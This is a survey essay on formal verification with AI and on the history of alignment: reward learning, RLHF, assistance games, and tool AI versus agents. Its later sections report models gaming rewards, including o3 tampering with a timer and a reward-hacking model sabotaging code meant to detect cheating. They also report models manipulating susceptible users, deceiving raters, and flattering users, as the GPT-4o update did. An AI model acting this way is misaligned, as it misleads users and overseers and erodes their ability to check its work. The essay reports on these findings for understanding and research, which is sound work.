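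According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude produced about 180 million lines of proof, or around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. A line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so the ratio per line of C would usually exceed the 66 lines of proof per line of program that Dijkstra found ridiculous.

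Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. De Millo and colleagues had imagined a programmer who changes the program again and again and gets "NOT VERIFIED" every time. In this project, attempts at proof exposed mistakes, Claude corrected them, and many of the repaired programs then passed, though some never did. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications of the targets it could not prove, and has invited others to check the work.

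The guarantee depends on a model of the computer, as Fetzer would have expected. The model covers only single-threaded programs that contain all their code in one file and have a fixed amount of memory, and it assumes the hardware works correctly. It describes a RISC-V processor, whereas most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors. Because the proofs are about compiled instructions, nobody has to trust the compiler, but the x86 version of the same library has different instructions and would need its own proof. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic published what it believes is the first such proof for a complete x86 program on Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is considerably harder to model.

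### Cost and scale

| Project | Property | Program | Proof | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2009 | Output behaves as the source program requires | A C compiler | About 42,000 lines, including the compiler | About 3 person-years |
| seL4, 2009 | Code does what a full specification requires | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
| Library proofs, 2026 | No crash, memory error or failed assertion | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | About 180 million lines | A few weeks, with Claude writing the proofs |

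The cost fell far and quickly, though somewhat less than the table suggests, because the library proofs establish a much weaker property than the other two. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's then-new programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert as its "project manager". In April 2026, Syme's *Lean Squad* described agents that had proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human labour, and had found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

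Faster proof writing also weakens the objection about changing software. De Millo and colleagues feared that every new version would need a new proof, and to some extent they may have been right. That need, a serious problem when a proof takes 20 person-years, becomes a minor one if an agent can write another in a few days.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" has held up better on scale. A library that reads XML files or unpacks compressed data is real software, but its clear purpose and narrow interface make it more like a large algorithm than a railway's payroll system. Nobody has yet verified a billing system with thousands of special cases, and cost may not be the main reason.

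### Proofs without readers

De Millo and colleagues were also wrong to predict in 1979 that "No community could develop" around formal proofs. According to Lean (2026), a presentation on the proof assistant's development, more than 750 people have contributed over 270,000 formal theorems. The contributors read and reuse one another's results, which De Millo and colleagues thought they would never have reason to do.

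The largest proofs have no human readers. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*, describes the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17 million lines of code. The Lean community has certified it as correct, although no human yet understands how it works. De Millo and colleagues would have found this absurd, and they had a point, because mathematicians want a proof to teach them something. But the user of an XML library only wants it not to crash, so for software, machine checking answers most of the objection that nobody reads the proofs.

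Machine-checked proofs can be trusted only if the checker is sound. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI hallucinations do little harm in proofs because a small, verified checker makes it "virtually impossible" to slip an invalid one through. Nine months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a bogus proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot, that Lean marked as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. One safeguard is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. This somewhat resembles the exchange of proofs between the American and Japanese topologists, but it does not depend on holding human readers' interest.

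Somebody also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes how Anthropic asked him to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had produced in 11 days. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

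### The gap between a specification and what people mean

Buzzard first asks of any formal proof whether the statement in the code is the one that people care about. He gives an example that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake couldn't mislead anyone for long, because a false statement has no proof. A statement that is true and provable but weaker than the one intended is more dangerous.

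Gaps between what a paper claims and what its code proves are common enough to matter. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which, by Xena's count, came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did. Checking the statement can also be hard. To confirm that a recent formal proof concerns the classification of finite simple groups, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of the difficult ones.

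The library proofs largely avoided this problem by proving that a program does not crash. That property means the same thing for every program, so nobody had to write a long specification for each one. But the proofs cover only part of what users want, since a program could return a wrong answer for every input and never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as breaches of the unwritten rules about how software should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

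Anthropic tried richer specifications in two cases. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This was possible because engineers had already agreed on a precise description. The second was an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. To check this, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases. Testing was a sensible way to compare the formal description with CPython itself, but De Millo and colleagues had said that nobody could remove this informal step.

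AI can write specifications too, which brings back the earlier worry about independence. If one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, all three can contain the same misunderstanding. The model can also write a specification that every program satisfies. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* mentions properties of the form "if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true". The newsletter is written by an expert in formal methods, who can usually get better results than his clients and wonders how much AI helps people without his expertise.

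Specialists who sell verification have reached a similar view. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who asked Claude to formalise a software toolkit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run cannot establish whether the code is correct, because the hard part is now choosing what to model and what to assume. They have a commercial interest in this view, but other evidence supports it. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a joint project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. A bug still turned up in the system because, as Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, the proofs had established strong properties only for certain parts.

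The objection about specifications has therefore weakened least since 1979. People can state many useful properties exactly, such as the absence of memory errors, so the objection was never a reason to expect verification to fail everywhere. It matters most where nobody can yet write down the requirement, as when a whole AI system must be harmless.

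## Learning goals from human behaviour, 2000–2026

In reward learning, a program infers the reward function from what people do, choose or rate, so nobody has to specify it by hand. Theorists pointed out early on that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants. The objection still holds, but companies now train AI assistants with a form of reward learning.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

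In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and training finds behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, infers the reward function from behaviour. This is attractive for a task like driving. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, anyone who writes the reward by hand must list everything a good driver does and decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. It would be easier to record good drivers and let a program work out the weights.

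Ng and Russell assumed that the person they observe acts optimally. A reward function then fits if, in every situation, the action the person takes leads to at least as much expected reward as any alternative. For a problem with a finite number of states, they proved that this amounts to

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a

Here R lists the reward for each state, P₁ and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving between states under the observed action and the alternative, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If every reward in R is zero, the left side is zero and the condition is met, so any way of driving counts as optimal.

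Many non-trivial reward functions can fit the same observed behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding preferences that were sensible but did not come from the data. Among the reward functions that fit, their algorithm favours those that make the observed action better than the next best one by a wide margin, and those whose values are small and are zero in most states.

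This ambiguity turned out to be manageable. Doubling every reward changes none of the person's choices, so failing to distinguish the original rewards from the doubled ones does no harm. Much of the remaining ambiguity goes away if the program can watch a person who acts optimally in enough different environments. The assumption that the person acts optimally matters much more, and Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

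### Cake, fruit and the Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge odds in regular ways, so their errors do not average out like noise. To allow for this, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both parts from it.

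Suppose a woman takes cake over fruit every time someone offers her both. At least three pairs of reward and planner fit.

| Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Cake |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the rewards are | Cake |

A robot trying to help her would bring cake if it accepted the first row and fruit if it accepted the second. If it accepted the third, it would have no reason to bring anything. More observation cannot help, because all three rows predict the same choice every time. The problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.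 Citing earlier work on corrupted rewards, they add that whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

The usual escape from results of this sort is to prefer simple explanations. The second row looks contrived, so perhaps a preference for simplicity would remove it. The main part of the paper argues that it would not. Measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument then runs as follows:

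1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. Each row of the table is easy to build from the behaviour. For the third, the program describes the behaviour and adds "do this and ignore the reward". The other two need only a rule that gives a point, or takes one away, for whatever the person would do anyway.
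3. All three pairs are therefore about as short as a pair can be.

A friend of the woman might give a fourth account, that she wants to eat fruit for her health but cannot resist cake within reach. This may well be true, but it is probably longer than the other accounts because it has to specify when temptation overrides her preference and by how much. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward gives an equally short account that predicts the same behaviour but reverses her preferences, so comparing accounts by simplicity cannot even distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

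The claim that the true account is longer is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true account is a single symbol. This is a fairly weak way around the result, since the inventor would already need to know the true account.

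Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that existing methods were "fundamentally and philosophically incapable" of finding a reasonable reward function for a human, however powerful they became. In the same paper, they wrote that this was "no reason for despair". People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions and proposed finding a small set of them to build in. This remains possible because the theorem only rules out inferring a reward function from behaviour and simplicity without further assumptions.

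### Informal doubts

Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, had made much the same point in 2015, without a theorem. He asked how to find any reasonable account of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything that person would do after any sequence of observations. He called this the easy goal inference problem and thought it was far from solved.

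Christiano argued that a system meant only to match an expert can copy the expert, so a more accurate model is always better, but a system meant to outperform the expert has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes. Its success then depends mainly on its model of those mistakes, which cannot be checked by measuring how accurately it predicts behaviour. Christiano thought simple error models were good enough for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also suspected that any principled answer to what the human brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone is looking for.

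A separate doubt was that a reward function could be nearly right and still be disastrous once a powerful system maximised it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued since the 2000s that human values have many parts and that leaving out even one could ruin the outcome. His best-known example is boredom. A system that valued everything people value except novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

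None of these people called the direction hopeless. Christiano described goal inference as "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem" in the same essay that set out its difficulty. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) is among the most pessimistic documents in the field, but he wrote in it that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He argued that researchers were not on course to solve them in time.

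Rohin Shah came closest to recommending that researchers work on something else. In 2018 he republished Christiano's essay in a series on value learning, noting that understanding human biases seems "very hard to do even with infinite data". He argued over the series that learning one complete function for everything humans value was probably the wrong aim, and suggested that researchers instead build systems that follow human norms, learn what people want in particular areas, or keep asking for feedback. He offered this as an impression and expected many colleagues to disagree.

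The doubts and the successful method also developed at the same time, partly among the same people, so the direction was not simply dismissed and later revived. Christiano and his colleagues published the experiments that made reward learning practical in June 2017, six months before Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for much less than a complete account of what a person wants. Their raters did not have to demonstrate a task, only to recognise which of two attempts looked better. Three processes ran at the same time:

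1. An agent practised in a simulation, and training adjusted it to raise its predicted reward.
2. Software picked pairs of clips from the practice, each one or two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who chose the better one. The person could also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and its output served as the reward in the first process.

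The reward model scores each moment of a clip. If the scores add up to r₁ for the first clip and r₂ for the second, the model's predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles how chess ratings predict the winner. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so even a very large lead could not raise the prediction above 95%.

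With 700 comparisons from people, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, although the agent never saw the true score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned a good deal on most games and beat the standard method on the driving game Enduro, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. On Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody knew how to write a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

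The method also reduced the cost of human feedback. A person cannot score thousands of hours of an agent's practice, but these raters judged less than 1% of it. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for one Atari run, so there was little to gain from making feedback any cheaper.

### From backflips to language models

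OpenAI then applied the method to text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues began with GPT-3, a language model that often ignored what the user asked for. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. The researchers trained GPT-3 first to imitate the example answers, then to score well on a reward model fitted to the rankings. They called the result InstructGPT, and the general method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

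The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased on two standard tests.

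The test behind these results favoured the method, since the raters came from the same team that had supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also used a second group of raters who had produced none of the data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That makes overfitting to the tastes of individual contractors unlikely, but it does not show what a wider public would prefer.

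### Which assumption the comparison methods drop

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how a person's choices relate to their wants. Anyone who uses the Bradley–Terry formula, however, assumes that raters tend to pick what they want and that their errors are random. Armstrong and Mindermann had said that any working method would need a normative assumption of this kind.

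The ambiguity remains in the data. If the formula had a minus sign in front of each r, it would describe raters who tend to pick the worse clip. The same labels would then produce a reward model with every score reversed, and it would fit them equally well. In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the reward during a training run. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished.

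Comparison methods also change the goal from finding a person's true reward function across a whole life to finding a score that predicts approval on a certain kind of task. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values". Other researchers have been less careful. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

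The formula still cannot account for systematic errors. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, it treats confidence as something they want, and training produces more confident answers. The cake example has the same problem. More labels would not help, because the labels are the source of the error. Christiano's question about which parts of human behaviour are mistakes is just as hard as it was in 2015. The answer has not mattered much for most uses so far, since a rater can usually tell a good summary from a bad one. It matters more as models take on work that raters cannot easily judge.

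### Assistance games

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to make inferring the human's goal part of the robot's task. They proposed a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

The robot's uncertainty affects how it acts, so nobody has to program a rule about when to ask the user what she wants. Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that she wants cake and a 40% chance that she wants fruit. The right dessert is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1 because it is a nuisance. Serving cake at once has an expected value of 0.6 and asking first has a value of 0.9, so the robot asks. If it were 95% sure she wanted cake, it would serve the cake without asking.

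Classical inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as an expert who works alone while the robot watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that working this way is not the human's best policy in an assistance game, because the human can do better by spending effort on teaching. For example, a cook with a robot helper might start with the ingredient that reveals the recipe, even if another would be more convenient.

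Assistance games were hard to solve because the robot has to keep a probability for every goal the human might have, and plan for how each of its own actions, and each human response, would change those probabilities. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) offered a faster method but described solving such games as "thus far" intractable. For years researchers studied small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues wrote in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that assistance games had been "largely dismissed in complex settings" because the challenges looked insurmountable. A solution also needs a model of how people respond to the assistant, and a poor model produces an assistant that fails with real people.

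Laidlaw and colleagues tested this judgement in a version of Minecraft where a human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the blueprint. They share a score, gaining a point for each correct block and losing one for each wrong block. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

The researchers first tried training the assistant with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues had used. With the basic version of PPO, the assistant contributed nothing to the house, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. Its network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses these predictions to try out sequences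 of moves before picking one.

Working with a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the human's moves from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved only four moves. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They were particularly impressed when they broke one or two misplaced blocks and AssistanceZero removed the rest.

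This experiment is good evidence against the claim that assistance games are too hard to compute at any interesting scale. Modelling the human also proved easier than people had feared, at least in this case. The best human model combined planning with imitation of five people over 18 recorded sessions. But the experiment avoids the ambiguity of human wants, because the players had a blueprint and the researchers could count correct blocks.

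Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is awkward to apply in this setting because a rater can hardly say whether a step left is better than a step up. They left language models for future work but sketched an approach. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which knows the task, would judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low score. The plan is reasonable, but the judge's verdict is again a learned reward, so any flaws in the judge would affect it.

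### Exploiting a learned reward

Systems find flaws in hand-written rewards as well as learned ones. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a boat-racing game in which an agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Learned rewards are closer to what people meant, as intended, but they are accurate only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen. Training pushes the system towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour no rater has looked at.

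In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true goal. In the tennis-like game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training largely fixed this, because raters could mark down each new unwanted behaviour as it appeared.

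Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its labels. If a system generates many answers and keeps the one that a small reward model scores highest, the true score roughly follows

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far this selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more labels delay the fall. In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model, which keeps it on the useful side of the peak but also limits what it can learn.

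Raters can correct the tricks they notice, so the ones they miss are worse. Laidlaw and colleagues note that people who are fooled into approving unhelpful actions give the system an incentive to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training made a model better at persuading time-pressed raters that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them but behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the manipulation.

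In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the model flattered users and praised bad ideas. The company traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had approved responses they liked at the time, but many of them objected to how the model behaved after training on those ratings. OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because flattery is easy to notice once people look for it.

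### Understanding values and acting on them

Language models have weakened the argument from complexity. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asked whether MIRI's researchers should now think alignment is easier than they once did, given how well GPT-4 follows directions and moral constraints. People had worried that nobody could write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. GPT-4 can make that distinction when asked, about as well as an ordinary person. A programmer could therefore specify human values in a single line of code that asks the model to judge each outcome.

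MIRI's researchers replied that they had never doubted that a capable AI would understand human values. They thought the hard part was getting a system to act on those values, and a correct judgement from one model does not make another model act on it. Barnett had explicitly said that he was not attributing that doubt to them. He argued that a judgement people can use is worth more than knowledge they cannot extract from a system. He seems right, since the problem had looked so hard in large part because people had no function that produced such judgements.

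The two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett roughly meant what people say when asked, while MIRI often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer. GPT-4 is good evidence about the first, but Christiano's limit applies to the second, because a model that reproduces human judgement also reproduces its mistakes.

GPT-4 does not refute the theorem either. Someone who writes "I ate the cake, but I meant to have the fruit" has distinguished what they wanted from what they did by mistake, and a model trained on billions of such remarks can learn to do the same. This works only if people's remarks about themselves are mostly sincere and correct, which is plausible but, again, could not be established from behaviour alone.

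Evidence from 2025 favours MIRI's distinction between understanding what people want and acting on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the timer that measured how fast its program ran. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. o3 evidently understood that the user didn't want it to cheat, but training had rewarded high scores, and tampering with the timer was a way to get one.

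In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The experiment provides little evidence about how often RLHF goes wrong, because the rewards came from automatic tests rather than human ratings, but it does show that a flaw in the reward for one task can affect a model's behaviour far beyond that task.

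## AI that answers but does not act, 2012–2026

An AI system with a wrong goal does the most damage when it acts on that goal, so one way to limit the damage is to build AI that answers questions and leaves the acting to people. Critics rarely called this impossible, but they predicted that people would prefer agents, systems that act to achieve goals, and that AI built only to answer would lose out to agents or turn into them.

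### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

The proposal became widely known through a charity evaluation. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his main objections was that the institute took for granted that an advanced AI would be an agent.

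Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can ignore the route, and the program has no reason to trick her. He thought an AI far more intelligent than people could work the same way. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent.

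Karnofsky thought that people who had already discussed "oracle AI" mostly imagined an agent locked in a box, whereas his tool would have no goals to restrain. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and conceded that his organisation had not answered the point clearly in writing.

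### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design but denied that it was obviously safe. He mainly criticized the step in which the program shows its plan to the user. A superhuman plan may be too complicated to show in full, so the program needs a standard for choosing an explanation. If it chooses by how good the outcome is, it may give a false explanation that leads the user to do the right thing. If it chooses by how accurate the user's beliefs become, it may make a true statement that does harm, such as a grim prognosis that makes a patient give up on treatment.

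Users may also be unable to check the answer. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, they may have to trust that the protein will fold as predicted. Leaving the final decision to a person then adds little safety.

Yudkowsky's point about explanations applies only to programs that select text for its effect on the reader. Google Maps does not do this, but the point fits chatbots trained on human approval fairly well. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 could flatter users into bad decisions just by writing text.

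Karnofsky had also argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that most code acts without asking anyone, and that people notice the few programs that do ask. His examples were the software that adjusts a car's fuel mix and trading programs that place orders in microseconds.

### Why people would choose agents

A few years later, the essayist Gwern Branwen built on this observation in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He predicted that agents would outcompete tool AIs because they are more useful and learn better.

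The argument about usefulness relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person's share of the total time is h, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. If a person's approval takes half the time needed to make a trade, even an infinitely fast program only doubles the speed. As AI improves, the person accounts for more of the delay. Suppose an AI writes a program in one minute and a person reviews it in an hour. A faster AI could save less than 2% of the time, but dropping the review would save more than 98%.

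People may also stop improving the results. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the programs' suggestions, and by around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

The less familiar argument is that a program can learn from fewer results if it chooses what to study. Suppose it has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, to the nearest milligram. It needs about a thousand results if the doses are picked at random, but only about ten if it can choose each dose, because it can halve the range every time. Gwern's best real example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict the moves in human games and became superhuman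 only by playing against itself.

He also offered a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. The claim is nearly true by definition, but it concerns the best possible systems with enough data, and it ignores safety. Many of his examples of useful "actions" also take place inside the computer. Attention, for instance, lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, and a system that only answers questions can use it too. Even the drug program could recommend the next dose and let a doctor decide whether to test it, although that would take longer.

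*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool AI could become an agent. A tool that looks for the best plan must consider all its owner's resources, including the AI itself. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI carry out the work. The owner would still have to agree, but many probably would.

These arguments leave open whether anyone can build a tool AI. They mostly imply a lower V in the inequality p × V > C, because a safe tool does little good if everybody else is running agents. Gwern called reliance on tools a "highly unstable equilibrium". Karnofsky had anticipated part of this in 2012. He replied that a programmer greedy enough to launch a dangerous agent would also ignore theories of safe goals, so security measures were needed to stop such people. That was a fair answer to the Singularity Institute, but it did not explain how to stop ordinary companies from selling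 agents to willing customers.

### AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, challenged the forecast in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI research could speed up without any single program rewriting itself. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expected narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency.

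Drexler did not deny that agents could be dangerous. He wrote in a later post that the importance of such concerns was "assumed, not debated". *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes this post.

Drexler's account fits how companies sell AI, as paid work on particular tasks, better than it fits the technology. A single general model now translates documents, writes code and answers medical questions, whereas he expected many specialised systems. Limiting an agent's task also restricts the agent less than it seems to. A coding agent that works for several hours and then stops has done a bounded job, but it may have taken thousands of actions that nobody approved.

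### The two parts of Scientist AI

The most ambitious revival came from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025). In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. They suggested using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and support research on how to build more powerful AI safely.

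The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer if the theory is true)

Suppose an agent wants to delete some files from a hospital's server. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the files are old copies and deleting them would do no harm. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that some are still in use and deleting them has a 50% chance of causing harm. The average risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%, which is probably enough to block the deletion. A system that used only the most probable theory would report no risk.

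### How Scientist AI is supposed to avoid goals

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goals, and the ability to affect the world. It proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two. Keeping goals out is difficult because a system can pick them up from its training. Gwern thought the danger of agents emerging inside tool AIs was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

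*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses imitation by changing the training data. Software would rewrite most text as a record of who said what, and reserve plain factual statements for things like direct measurements and proved theorems. If a novel contains a robot's plea not to be switched off, the system would learn that a novelist wrote the plea. It would have to explain why she wrote it, and would have no reason to copy it. When a source claims that X is true, the system must also estimate whether X is true.

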